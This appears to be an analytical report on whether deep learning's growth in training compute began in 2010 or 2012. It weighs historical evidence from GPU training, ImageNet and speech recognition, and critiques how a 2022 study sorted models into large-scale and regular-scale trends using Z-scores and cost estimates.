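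BIC's penalty for extra parameters matters when the models being compared have different numbers of parameters. Allowing a jump adds one parameter, which raises the penalty by 4.8 points with 117 systems. The jump is worth including only if it improves the fit by more than that.

The researcher would then need an interval for the date, which a bootstrap can supply if it repeats the whole search in every sample. The 2022 paper's bootstrap kept the split fixed. Systems from the same laboratory should enter or leave a sample together, so that IDSIA's four networks do not count as independent evidence. The bootstrap should also vary the early compute estimates by more than a factor of two, since they are less reliable.

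If the possible second change in late 2015 is real, fitting only one break could give the wrong date for the first. One solution is to fit two breaks at once, using methods that Bai and Perron developed in 1998. *Rethinking Nonstationarity in Time Series* (2025) describes a fast way to do this, which reuses results from shorter stretches of data instead of testing every combination of dates from scratch. A simpler solution is to leave out everything after 2015, but that discards most of the data from the fast period.

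The trend may also have no break at all. Epoch AI suggested in 2024 that the difference in growth before and after 2010 could reflect a smooth acceleration. Even then, a search for a kink would return a date, because some date always fits best. Testing for a break therefore requires comparing the kinked line with smooth curves as well as with a straight line.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared competing trend shapes, though for AI test results instead of training compute. It fitted eight kinds of trend to each of four measures of AI ability. One was a line that could include a kink if this improved the BIC, and others curved upward smoothly. The researchers fitted each trend to the earlier data and checked how well it predicted the later data, then repeated this with progressively more data. They found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures,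 but several accelerating trends predicted about equally well, so they could not determine a precise growth rate. The same could easily happen with compute around 2010, where the data are much sparser.

### No published search spans 2010

No published analysis appears to have searched for a break in the training compute trend using data from both sides of 2010. Published analyses that estimate a break date look at later changes. Epoch AI's 2024 search used only models from 2010 onward, and Lohn fitted a kinked line to show a slowdown among the largest models.

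Others start from 2010 for practical reasons. Epoch AI leaves earlier models out of its current chart to focus on recent trends. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on competition between states that uses Epoch AI's data, "arbitrarily selected 2010" because it was the first year with values for compute, training time and dataset size.

A useful search would need many more old systems. The standard error of the crossing date shrinks with the square root of their number, so cutting it from 1.5 years to six months would take nine times as many systems as the 19 in the 2022 paper, or about 170. That would give a 95% interval about two years wide, just narrow enough for a fair chance of distinguishing 2010 from 2012. Epoch AI's full database contains 215 models from before 2010, so the search may be possible if enough of them have usable compute estimates.

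## The historical evidence that deep learning began before AlexNet

The trend lines have almost the same slopes whether the fast period starts in 2010 or 2012, so Sevilla and colleagues chose 2010 based on the history of the field. Many accounts date deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, to AlexNet in 2012. Sevilla and colleagues write that people associate AlexNet with its large size, training on GPUs, and better performance than older methods. They list earlier systems with some or all of these features, and add that speech researchers were turning to deep learning before AlexNet. They call the date "up for reasonable debate".

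The original papers partly support this argument. By 2010, researchers had trained deep networks on GPUs and set a record with one, but only for recognising small images of handwritten digits. Most computer vision researchers switched to deep networks only after AlexNet.

### What AlexNet did

ImageNet is a collection of millions of labelled photographs. From 2010 its organisers ran a yearly competition in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. A program could name five categories for each photograph and made an error if none was right. The competition's site, ImageNet (2012), lists 30 September 2012 as that year's final deadline and 13 October as the date of the full results.

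*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes AlexNet, a convolutional network with 60 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A convolutional network looks for the same small patterns in every part of an image. A single AlexNet network had an error rate of 18.2%. Averaging the predictions of five networks lowered the rate to 16.4%, and adding two that had also trained on a larger set of ImageNet photographs lowered it to 15.3%. The next-best team, which relied on hand-designed image features, had an error rate of 26.2%.

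OpenAI's estimate of AlexNet's training compute covers a single network. The five behind the 16.4% result would have needed about five times as much.

### Size and depth

The table compares AlexNet with the main earlier networks in the argument. It counts every layer with adjustable weights, including the output layer.

| Network | Year | Parameters | Layers | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raina's largest network | 2009 | 100 million | 4 | 1 GPU |
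| Cireşan's most accurate network | 2010 | 12.1 million | 6 | 1 GPU |
| Cireşan's deepest network | 2010 | 8.9 million | 10 | 1 GPU |
| AlexNet | 2012 | 60 million | 8 | 2 GPUs |

Sevilla and colleagues trace models as large as AlexNet back to the early 2000s. Their earliest example, a 2001 object detector by Viola and Jones, is a chain of simple classifiers, not a neural network. A better example is *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, in which Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) trained deep belief networks, which learn patterns from unlabelled images one layer at a time. Their networks had about 100 million parameters, while earlier networks of this type had 1.6 to 3.8 million. But their experiments with these networks measured training speed, so they do not show that the extra size improved accuracy.

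The evidence on depth comes from *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, in which Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) trained five networks with two to nine hidden layers (those between input and output) on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Sevilla and colleagues compare the nine hidden layers with eight in AlexNet, but AlexNet has only seven, because the eighth is its output layer. The corrected comparison supports their argument slightly more.

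The deepest network, however, had a higher error rate (0.44%) than a network with five hidden layers (0.35%). It also had fewer parameters, so this doesn't prove that the extra layers did harm. In AlexNet, removing any single convolutional layer made the results worse.

A network's size and depth do not determine its training compute. Cireşan and colleagues report more than 10^15 weight updates per network, at up to 5 × 10^9 a second. Their best digit network trained for 114.5 hours, which allows at most 2.1 × 10^15 updates. Each update takes about six operations across the forward and backward passes, so the network used between 6 × 10^15 and 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP. AlexNet used 40 to 80 times as much, but the digit network was already far above the old trend, which implies only about 2 × 10^14 FLOP for early 2010.

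### Training on graphics cards

Researchers trained neural networks on GPUs at least seven years before AlexNet, though at first they gained little speed. Steinkraus, Buck and Simard (2005), in *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, trained a two-layer network on MNIST. With 1,000 hidden units, the GPU was 3.3 times as fast as their ordinary CPU code. An optimised software library made the CPU 2.2 times as fast, which reduced the GPU's advantage to about 1.5-fold. With 200 hidden units, the optimised CPU code was faster than the GPU. The larger network had about 800,000 weights, roughly one seventy-fifth as many as AlexNet.

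A year later, *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* (Chellapilla, Puri and Simard, 2006) described three ways to speed up convolutional networks, one of which was to use GPUs. Programming GPUs was still awkward because researchers had to express their calculations as graphics operations. In 2007, NVIDIA removed this need by releasing CUDA, a general-purpose programming system for its GPUs.

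The gains soon became much larger. *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors* (Scherer and Behnke, 2009) reported training about 100 times as fast as before. Cireşan and colleagues reported a 40-fold speed-up. Raina and colleagues found their GPU 12 to 72 times as fast as even well-optimised processor code for networks with fully connected layers. For a network with 45 million parameters, processing a million examples took 29 minutes on the GPU and more than a day on a dual-core processor.

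These papers show that GPU training was practical by 2009, but not how many researchers used it. Sevilla and colleagues say that using GPUs to train large models was "already common" in 2010, and OpenAI calls GPU use uncommon before 2012, but neither counted users.

In 2011, a team from Amsterdam used a conventional classifier trained on a GPU to win the ImageNet contest for locating objects, so GPU training had spread beyond neural networks. But ImageNet (2012) gives short descriptions of seven teams' methods from the following year's competition, and only AlexNet's mentions GPUs. Some of the other teams may have used them without saying so. Still, this limited evidence is closer to OpenAI's account, at least for computer vision.

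Researchers could also train large networks without GPUs. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (Ranzato, Monga and colleagues, 2012) describes training a network with a billion connections on 16,000 ordinary processor cores for three days.

### Record results before 2012

Sevilla and colleagues say that Cireşan's group made "substantial improvements" on MNIST. The 2010 network misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, and the previous record was 39. With a difference of only four, the ranking could easily reverse on another set of 10,000 digits. AlexNet's improvement was much larger, since it made 37% fewer errors than the next team even without extra training data.

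The 2010 result showed that a plain network, without convolutions or a separate stage of unlabelled training, could match more complicated ones if it was large enough. An earlier plain network with one hidden layer had an error rate of 0.70%, twice that of the 2010 network. The result did not show neural networks overtaking other methods, because the earlier MNIST record also belonged to a neural network, and a convolutional network had reached an error rate of 0.40% in 2003.

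In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011), the same laboratory got stronger results by combining several networks, beating every method published until then. Sevilla and colleagues also cite its victory over conventional methods in a traffic-sign competition. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark's *Schedule* lists the final between 31 July and 5 August 2011, more than a year before AlexNet.

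That victory resembles AlexNet's more closely than the digit record does, because the laboratory competed directly against other teams, some of which used conventional methods. But it attracted far less attention, and it did not need an unusual amount of compute. Epoch AI estimates that the laboratory's traffic-sign networks used only 2.5 times as much compute as the old trend would predict.

A language model that Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues published in 2010 is better evidence for an early rise in compute. Sevilla and colleagues report that it beat all competitors on a task based on text from the *Wall Street Journal*, and it used about 200 times as much compute as the old trend predicts.

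### Speech recognition

Speech recognition provides evidence that a whole field was changing its methods before AlexNet. Sevilla and colleagues begin with a 2009 workshop organised by Li Deng, Dong Yu and Geoffrey Hinton. The workshop's description suggested that the field would need "deep architectures with efficient learning algorithms" to overcome its difficulties. In 2012, Hinton and researchers from four leading speech laboratories published what they called their shared view, broadly that deep learning would bring major advances.

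The workshop shows that some researchers wanted a change, and the joint statement shows that leading laboratories had accepted it by 2012. They could have adopted deep learning at any time in between, and this evidence does not show whether 2010 or 2011 is more likely. Hinton helped to organise the workshop, write the statement and develop AlexNet, so these events are not fully independent. Still, the agreement of four laboratories is good evidence that speech researchers did not need AlexNet to convince them.

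### The case for 2012

Computer vision changed later and more abruptly. The table gives the lowest classification error in each ImageNet competition among entries that used only the supplied training data. The figures come from the organisers' history, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) reports that nobody entered a deep network in the first two years.

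| Year | Teams | Teams using deep networks | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 11 | None | 28.2% |
| 2011 | 4 | None | 25.8% |
| 2012 | 6 | 1 | 16.4% |
| 2013 | 24 | Most | 11.7% |
| 2014 | 36 | Almost all | 6.7% |

None of the 15 teams in the first two competitions tried deep learning, so it was probably not yet widespread in computer vision in 2010. Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, three pioneers of deep learning, later wrote that most researchers in computer vision and machine learning had "largely forsaken" convolutional networks until the 2012 competition. As advocates of these networks, they had reason to stress this neglect, but the list of entries supports their account.

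AlexNet's developers also made it easy to copy by publishing their GPU code. *Some Improvements on Deep Convolutional Neural Network Based Image Classification* (2013) describes how Andrew Howard built on that code for his entry the next year. Competing alone, he reached an error rate of 13.6%, lower than AlexNet's.

The switch to deep learning still took time. In the 2013 contest for detecting several objects in an image, the winning team relied mainly on hand-designed features and used a convolutional network only to rescore the results. The 2017 journal reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* says that the vision community switched "over the next year or two". General adoption in computer vision began in 2012 and was nearly complete among ImageNet teams by 2014.

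### Invention, adoption and the compute trend

The start of deep learning can mean the first use of its methods, their general adoption, or a change in the growth of training compute. The evidence for 2010 mostly concerns first use. Researchers had been training small networks on GPUs since 2005, and in 2010 Cireşan's group used GPUs to train a network with many layers that achieved a record result. General adoption may have begun in 2010 in speech recognition, but it came later in computer vision.

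The compute trend could have changed before most researchers adopted the new methods. The databases record notable systems, so a few laboratories training unusually large networks could raise the trend on their own. The early GPU work is therefore relevant to dating the change, even though few groups did it.

But moving to GPUs raises compute only once. A 40-fold speed-up adds 1.6 orders of magnitude (OOM), as much as the fast trend gains on the slow one in about three and a half years. After that, compute grows only as fast as the hardware improves, unless developers use more chips, use them more efficiently or train for longer. Cireşan and colleagues estimated that computing power per euro had grown 100- to 1,000-fold per decade. That is 0.2 to 0.3 OOM a year, less than half the rate of the fast trend.

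OpenAI attributes the growth after 2012 mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. Using more chips explains little of the earlier growth between the two best-documented GPU projects, Cireşan's best network and AlexNet. Cireşan's network took 4.8 days to train on one card and AlexNet took five to six days on two, so card time rose only about 2.3-fold while compute rose at least 38-fold. The rest came from faster cards and more efficient use of them.

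These events would be consistent with a jump in compute around 2010, when a few laboratories moved to GPUs, followed by faster growth from about 2012, when AlexNet's success gave developers a reason to spend more. They would also be consistent with a change in the growth rate in 2010. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to fit a trend in which the jump and the change in growth rate can have different dates.

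## How models were sorted into large-scale and regular-scale

The jump that Sevilla and colleagues dated to late 2015 concerns only the large-scale models, so whether it happened depends heavily on which models are counted as large-scale.

Sevilla and colleagues first picked the large-scale models by looking at a chart of the data, then searched for a numerical threshold that would select the same ones. They call the selection an "intuitive decision" that they justified afterwards, and acknowledge that the data allow other interpretations. They used the same procedure to choose the low-compute outliers that they left out.

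A threshold that researchers adjust until it reproduces a group they have already picked is certain to match that group, unlike a threshold fixed in advance, which might not have matched any visible group. The rule makes the sorting easier to repeat, but it adds no evidence that the group is real.

### The Z-score rule

The Z-score measures how far a model lies above or below others from around the same time:

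Z = (log₁₀ C − m) ÷ s

Here C is the model's training compute, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of log₁₀ compute among models from around the same time. A model from late 2015 or later is large-scale if Z is at least 0.76. Sevilla and colleagues exclude models of any date with Z below −2 and treat the rest as regular-scale.

Suppose the neighbouring models' log10 training compute has a mean of 18.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, so a typical one used about 3 × 10^18 FLOP. The cutoff for large-scale models is 18.5 + 0.76 × 1.5 = 19.64, or about 4.4 × 10^19 FLOP, which is 14 times the typical amount. A model trained with 10^20 FLOP has a Z-score of 1.0 and is large-scale, while one trained with 10^19 FLOP has a Z-score of 0.33 and is regular-scale. The lower limit is 15.5, or about 3 × 10^15 FLOP.

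A model's label can change when its neighbours change, even if its own compute stays the same. The table starts with 20 neighbours like those in the example and then adds a few more.

| Neighbours | Mean | Standard deviation | Cut (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 models | 18.5 | 1.50 | 4.4 × 10^19 |
| The same 20, plus five small models of 10^16.5 FLOP | 18.1 | 1.56 | 1.9 × 10^19 |
| The same 20, plus two huge models of 10^23 FLOP | 18.9 | 1.93 | 2.4 × 10^20 |

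Adding the small models to the original 20 changes a model with 3 × 10^19 FLOP from regular-scale to large-scale, while adding the huge ones changes a model with 10^20 FLOP from large-scale to regular-scale. Both kinds of addition occur in practice. Larger databases contain more small models, and AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero used so much compute that they raise the threshold for models published around the same time. If the window extends two years in each direction, AlphaGo Zero affects the threshold for every model published from October 2015 to October 2019.

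The window also makes it easier for the newest models to count as large-scale. A model from February 2022, when the data end, is compared only with older models. If their dates are evenly spaced over the previous two years, they are a year older on average, and typical compute a year earlier was less than a quarter of its February 2022 level. The new model therefore needs only about three times the typical compute of its own date to count as large-scale, while a model in the middle of the period needs about 14 times.

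Comparing models across fields makes this worse. Sevilla and colleagues also fitted a separate trend for each field, and by early 2022 their line for language models had reached 2 × 10^23 FLOP, compared with 6 × 10^21 for vision and 6 × 10^22 for all systems. An average language model from that time would have used about 15 times as much compute as a typical neighbour from the previous two years. With a standard deviation of 1.5, that puts it almost exactly at the cutoff for large-scale models. Some recent models could therefore be classified as large-scale mainly because they process language and appear near the end of the dataset.

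### What the threshold builds in

On a bell curve, about 22% of values lie at least 0.76 standard deviations above the mean, or 23% after excluding values with Z below −2. Sevilla and colleagues' comparison of different thresholds included 83 models from 2016 to 2022. If all 83 came from a single population with bell-shaped scatter, about 19 would still qualify as large-scale. The actual number was 20, so the count is not evidence of a separate group, though one could still exist.

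The rule also fixes the date when large-scale models begin, so it cannot show that they first appeared in late 2015. Sevilla and colleagues applied the upper threshold only to models from that date onward, although earlier models also varied widely in compute. Two systems from late 2013 in OpenAI's sample, for instance, differed about 230-fold. If the rule were applied to models from 2010 to 2015, it would probably label some of them large-scale as well.

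Sevilla and colleagues normally removed only low outliers, because they were interested in models that pushed the limits of compute. They say the excluded systems often came from relatively new fields, such as programs for poker, the card game Hanabi and hide-and-seek. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), which used a later version of the same database, kept the low outliers because its author was not confident enough in the reasons for removing them. Since there are few such systems, keeping or removing them affects the overall growth rate less than the labels of models close to the low threshold.

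### Conflicting descriptions and counts

The 2022 paper describes the rule inconsistently. The text gives a window of 1.5 years on either side for finding low outliers and describes the method for large models as similar, but a note to the table of definitions gives two years. The text also applies the upper threshold "after 2016", but the results include AlphaGo Fan, the first version of AlphaGo, from late 2015.

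The number of large-scale models also varies. Besides the counts of 16 and 19 already mentioned, the chart that marks the outliers shows 20. One table lists 7 large-scale models through the end of 2017 and 15 after that, which makes 22, but gives 19 for the whole period. The text reports five low outliers, while the chart shows seven.

Some of these differences probably arose when Sevilla and colleagues revised the paper. The chart of outliers showed 19 large-scale models and five low ones in the first version and shows 20 and seven in the revised one, but several other counts stayed the same. The written description is therefore not enough to reconstruct the large-scale group exactly, and in a set this small, a difference of four models is a fifth or more of the data. None of this suggests that the group was chosen to produce a particular growth rate.

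### Clear members and borderline systems

The clearest large-scale models include the versions of AlphaGo and AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. They also include the language models GPT-3, from OpenAI, and Megatron-Turing NLG, which Microsoft and NVIDIA developed together. These systems used far more compute than most others from around the same time, so they would still count as large-scale if the rule changed slightly.

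Sevilla and colleagues name thirteen other systems that they could reasonably place on either side:

| Field | Borderline systems |
|---|---|
| Games | Libratus (poker), OpenAI Five (the video game Dota 2) |
| Language | Megatron-LM, T5-3B, Turing NLG, GShard (dense), Switch, PanGu-α, HyperCLOVA |
| Images | iGPT-XL, DALL-E |
| Proteins | ProtT5-XXL |
| Automated network design | NASv3 |

Thirteen is a lot compared with a group of 16 to 20. If the large-scale models were clearly distinct, the cut should fall in a gap with few models. Instead, lowering the threshold from 0.76 to 0.54 adds twelve models, increasing the group from 20 to 32. A bell curve would have about six of the 83 models in that range. A gap might exist higher up, among the most extreme systems, but there is none just below the chosen cut.

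The large-scale trend has so few points that a single borderline system can noticeably change it. Suppose 16 large-scale models appear at regular intervals from September 2015 to February 2022, with compute doubling every 9.9 months. Adding one model with a tenth of the compute the trend predicts lengthens the doubling time to 11.4 months if the model comes at the end of the period, and shortens it to 8.8 months if it comes at the beginning. Adding such a model at the end of a regular-scale trend with 72 models over twelve years would change the doubling time by less than a tenth of a month.

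Sevilla and colleagues found only small differences in growth when they tried lower thresholds, and the effects of borderline systems from different dates can partly cancel out. In their summary of the paper, they acknowledged that the exact threshold was debatable and that more data was needed to be certain of the trends. The stable growth rates show that the results do not depend on one precise threshold, but the models above it may not form a natural group, since the upper part of a single population could also have a stable growth rate.

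Epoch AI later updated the group, again relying on visual judgement. It took the large-scale systems from the 2022 paper and added five newer ones after inspecting a chart of training costs, bringing the total to 25. Four of the additions were language models (Chinchilla, PaLM, OPT-175B and Minerva), and the fifth, Parti, generated images. All five were large, but they were not selected using the rule that defined the original group.

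Choosing models by their distance from a trend can also distort growth rates. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of selecting the largest models. Most gave similar growth in training costs, but taking the models furthest above the trend line left out many early systems and made growth look slower. Cottier and colleagues also objected that this method depends on which smaller models are in the database, and preferred to take the ten largest models at each date.

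Their test measured dollar costs and did not use Z-scores, so it does not directly show an error in the 2022 results. But both methods define a large model by comparing it with smaller ones, and so share a weakness. The cutoff was also easier to meet at the end of the 2022 data, which could flatten the large-scale trend by admitting recent models that would not have qualified if they had been compared with later models too.

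### Did companies start to spend differently?

Sevilla and colleagues also give a reason, independent of the threshold, for putting large-scale models in a separate category. They suggest that from 2016 on, companies were willing to spend much more on a few flagship projects than earlier trends predicted. They cite rough costs of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for AlphaStar and $4.6 million for GPT-3.

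Companies had plausible reasons to spend so much on large-scale models. AlphaGo and AlphaStar attracted a lot of media attention, which may have justified their cost to DeepMind, and OpenAI charged customers to use GPT-3. If companies treated such projects as publicity or commercial products, they might have budgeted for them differently than for ordinary research.

But the costs are outside estimates, and other methods give very different figures. The $35 million for AlphaGo Zero comes from a 2018 blog post, *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* DeepMind had reported that the program played 29 million games against itself during its longer training run, but not how many machines it used. The post assumes 211 moves per game and about 0.8 seconds per move, which gives roughly 1.36 million machine-hours. Each machine had four TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips, which Google rented out for $6.50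 an hour each, so the total comes to about $35.4 million.

According to the post, an outsider would have paid this amount to repeat the run at public prices. DeepMind belongs to Google's parent company and did not have to pay Google's rental margin. The figure also excludes researchers' salaries.

Epoch AI estimated costs from training compute and the purchase price of chips, spread over two years of use. Its estimates were $1.5 million for AlphaGo Zero, less than a twentieth of the earlier figure, and $1.1 million for GPT-3, about a quarter of the earlier figure. Most of the difference for GPT-3 comes from Epoch AI's assumptions that a chip cost $0.52 an hour instead of $1.50 and that training achieved 35% of the chips' peak speed instead of 25%.

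The lower figures are not necessarily better. Epoch AI thought its own estimates were probably too low, and that AlphaGo Zero had cost at least about $17 million. It relied partly on a 2017 report in *Wired* that the program's hardware had cost up to $35 million. DeepMind could have used the same hardware for other projects, so the hardware's full price would overstate the cost of a single training run. Even with more detailed methods, Cottier and colleagues consider their estimates for individual models accurate only within a factor of three or four for GPUs and about five for TPUs.

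AlphaGo Zero was exceptionally expensive by any of these methods. In Epoch AI's data, its cost was 3.7 orders of magnitude (OOM) above the trend for all systems, or about 5,000 times as high. No system cost more until about four years later. But a single population can produce such extremes. If 124 models, the number in Epoch AI's dataset, scatter around a trend in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 OOM, the highest will on average be almost 3.9 OOM above it. A budget thousands of times the usual size is therefore not enough to establish a separate group, although this calculation cannot rule one out, because the disputed models themselves contribute to the scatter.

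The most expensive later models look less like a separate category. PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, cost about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero by Epoch AI's method, but was only 1.7 orders of magnitude above the trend. By then, many other systems had cost between $100,000 and $4 million. Either more developers had begun to spend at flagship levels, or spending was rising generally and AlphaGo Zero had been an unusually early and expensive example.

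Company funding does not separate the two groups either. Companies led the development of at least ten of the thirteen borderline systems, including Google's T5-3B and OpenAI's DALL-E. Budgets also varied by project, and a company that trained a flagship model could publish much smaller ones in the same year.

The dollar figures also add little evidence to the compute data. The estimates for AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3 are computing time multiplied by a price, and Epoch AI's main method divides training compute by a smooth trend in chip performance per dollar. A model that used an unusual amount of compute will therefore almost always appear to have an unusual budget. Records of what companies planned to spend, and why, would be better evidence. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledged that without inside knowledge, they could hardly tell whether these projects continued an existing trend or belonged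 to a different category.

Cottier and colleagues later found that the cost of training the largest models had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. They took the supposed start of the large-scale era from the 2022 paper and left out all earlier models, so their analysis cannot show whether spending jumped at that point.

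## Whether the large-scale models form a separate trend

The case for a separate large-scale trend depends on how well it explains the data, because neither the cutoff nor the cost estimates can show that these models are a distinct group. Sevilla and colleagues found that without these models, training compute grew at about the same rate before and after 2016. They also found a jump in record-setting compute around September 2015. They argued that separating the groups explains why OpenAI measured very fast growth up to 2018 while a later analysis found almost none.

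Splitting a single, widely scattered population in two would also produce most of these results. The jump in the records is harder to explain this way, but it depends on only a few systems and is probably smaller than the published trend lines suggest.

### Growth before and after 2016

| Period | Models | Number | Doubling time (95% interval) | Start and end of line (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
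| 2010–2016 | All | 20 | 5.3 months (3.9 to 8.5) | 6 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^18 |
| 2016–2022 | All | 79 | 6.7 months (4.9 to 10.0) | 1 × 10^19 to 5 × 10^22 |
| 2016–2022 | Regular-scale | 60 | 5.9 months (4.4 to 7.9) | 3 × 10^18 to 2 × 10^22 |
| 2016–2022 | Large-scale | 19 | 10.7 months (7.9 to 25.6) | 4 × 10^21 to 6 × 10^23 |

The regular-scale line starts at 3 × 10^18 FLOP, where the 2010–2016 line ends, and has nearly the same slope. Sevilla and colleagues say this continuity strengthens their belief that the large-scale models follow a separate trend.

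But the line before 2016 includes the models with the most compute, while the regular-scale line after 2016 leaves out the top quarter. Removing the top of any group lowers its average, whether or not the top is a separate population.

The published R² values give a rough estimate of how large this effect should be. After 2016, the trend accounts for 33% of the variation among all 79 models. If their dates are evenly spaced, a typical model lies about 1.35 orders of magnitude (OOM) from the line, a factor of 22. If that scatter is normally distributed, removing every model with a Z-score above 0.76 lowers the average by 0.52 OOM, or 3.3-fold. The two lines actually start at 1 × 10^19 and 3 × 10^18 FLOP, which is also a 3.3-fold difference.

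When all models on both sides of 2016 are included, the trend line steps up about threefold (0.5 OOM) that year. The standard error is also about 0.5 OOM, so the step could easily be chance. The doubling times of 5.3, 5.9 and 6.7 months don't settle whether there is a separate trend either, because each lies within the others' intervals.

### OpenAI's fast growth and Lyzhov's near-halt

In April 2021, Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, added newer systems to OpenAI's chart. The compute used for the largest training runs had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times between 2015 and 2018. Lyzhov estimated that staying on OpenAI's trend would have required about 100 times as much compute as GPT-3, at a cost of $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. (That seems too low. Extending OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling from AlphaGo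 Zero to April 2021 gives a shortfall of several thousandfold.)

Some of the estimates were uncertain. Lyzhov initially put AlphaStar at 2 × 10^23 FLOP, and a reader lowered this to 6 × 10^22 to correct a mix-up between single chips and boards that hold several. Another reader pointed to an earlier estimate of 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, under which the trend would have roughly continued. That estimate relied on reading an ambiguous blog post to mean that DeepMind had trained 600 agents for 14 days each. Lyzhov used figures from DeepMind's later scientific paper (12 agents for 44 days), which are probably more reliable.

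Sevilla and colleagues wanted to find out why their estimate of compute growth differed from OpenAI's, so they split their data at December 2017, when DeepMind published AlphaZero, its program for chess, shogi and Go. The table gives doubling times, with the number of models in brackets.

| Models | AlexNet to AlphaZero | AlphaZero to February 2022 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.7 months (31) | 4.5 months (62) | 5.7 months (93) |
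| Regular-scale | 4.5 months (24) | 4.2 months (47) | 5.7 months (72) |
| Large-scale, from September 2015 | 3.0 months (7) | 8.7 months (15) | 10.7 months (19) |

With twice as many systems over roughly the same years as OpenAI, they found that compute doubled every 3.7 months, almost the same as OpenAI's 3.4 months. OpenAI's small sample was therefore not the main reason for its fast rate.

They offer two readings of these results. In the first, training compute followed a single trend, doubling about every four months until the end of 2017 and about every five months after that. In the second, a large-scale trend split off in late 2015, and OpenAI got a fast rate because it mixed the large-scale models with the others. They prefer the second, partly because they believe funding changed drastically and partly because that reading seems to predict developments after 2017 better.

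With all models treated as a single trend, adding the years up to 2022 lengthens the doubling time from 3.7 to 5.7 months. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that this alone is enough to explain the difference from OpenAI's estimate, without a separate group of large-scale models. The slowdown from 3.7 to 4.5 months may not be real, since the intervals (2.8 to 6.2 and 3.3 to 7.1) mostly overlap.

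In every row, the doubling time for the whole period is longer than for either part because the fitted lines drop at the end of 2017. The line for all models ends at 1 × 10^21 FLOP and the next one starts at 5 × 10^19, a 20-fold drop. The regular-scale line drops fivefold and the large-scale line 30-fold. Separating the large-scale models makes the drop smaller for the rest but does not remove it, so both readings describe this part of the data poorly.

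Extending each trend from the end of 2017 to February 2022 at its earlier rate tests the claim about prediction. The results below are this report's calculations.

| Models | Forecast for February 2022 (FLOP) | End of the later fitted line (FLOP) | Forecast too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^23 | 120-fold |
| Regular-scale | 2.2 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^22 | 7-fold |
| Large-scale | 3 × 10^28 | 6 × 10^23 | 50,000-fold |

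Separating the groups would have greatly improved the forecast for regular-scale models, but the forecast for large-scale models would have been useless. The better regular-scale forecast is weak evidence that the groups are separate populations, because dropping a few extreme systems from the end of a trend line usually makes its slope more reliable. The large-scale trend fits the years after 2017 because Sevilla and colleagues used data from those years to estimate it.

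AlphaGo Zero's unusually high record in 2017 explains the near-halt in compute growth that Lyzhov found better than a slower large-scale trend does. By Lyzhov's estimates, GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute almost three years later. With a doubling time of 10.7 months, compute would have doubled more than three times in three years, but Lyzhov found less than one doubling.

### Record-setting models and the two AlphaGo programs

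In an online discussion of the paper, a reader argued that AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero were off-trend even among large-scale models. AlphaGo Master, which appeared in January 2017, used 22 times as much compute as any earlier system. AlphaGo Zero used twice as much as AlphaGo Master that October and kept the record for almost four years. The reader noted that growth had looked steep in 2018, when these programs were near the end of the trend line, and shallow in 2022, when they were in its first half.

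One of the paper's authors was sympathetic to this view and replied that including the two programs left the estimated slope of the large-scale trend about the same but made it much noisier.

The effect on record-setting models is clearer, but the paper reports it inconsistently. With both programs included, the text gives a doubling time of one year for 2016 to 2022, while the table gives 8.5 months (2.3 to 19.3). The fitted line rises from 4 × 10^21 to 1 × 10^24 FLOP, which implies a doubling time of about nine months, closer to the table's figure.

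Sevilla and colleagues report a doubling time of 7.5 months when the two programs are excluded, close to the 7.2 months for records set before 2016. The line also fits much better, with R² rising from 0.66 to 0.93. The printed interval for the doubling time must contain an error, because its median (7.6 months) is higher than its upper limit (7.1). Excluding the two programs increases the number of records from seven to nine, since later models no longer have to beat AlphaGo Zero.

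If AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero are outliers, the slow growth of the largest models mostly disappears, but a jump remains. The earlier record line ends at 3 × 10^18 FLOP, and the later one, without those two programs, starts at 1 × 10^21, about 330 times higher. This jump is the best evidence that something changed in late 2015.

The jump is probably smaller than 330-fold, because the earlier line seems to stop well before September 2015. The line rises 50-fold, which takes 3.4 years at a doubling time of 7.2 months. Its starting value matches the training compute of the language model that Mikolov and colleagues published in September 2010, so the line may end in early 2014. Extending it to September 2015 would raise its final value to about 2 × 10^19 FLOP and reduce the jump to about 50-fold.

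The larger sample of later models explains part of the remaining jump. The data contain four times as many models from 2016–2022 as from 2010–2016, and the highest value in a sample tends to rise with sample size. If the models follow a bell curve, the highest of 79 is on average 0.55 standard deviations above the highest of 20, which here means about six times as much compute. That leaves a roughly tenfold jump, and trend lines fitted to seven earlier and nine later records are too uncertain to show whether it is real.

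### What happens when one population is cut in two

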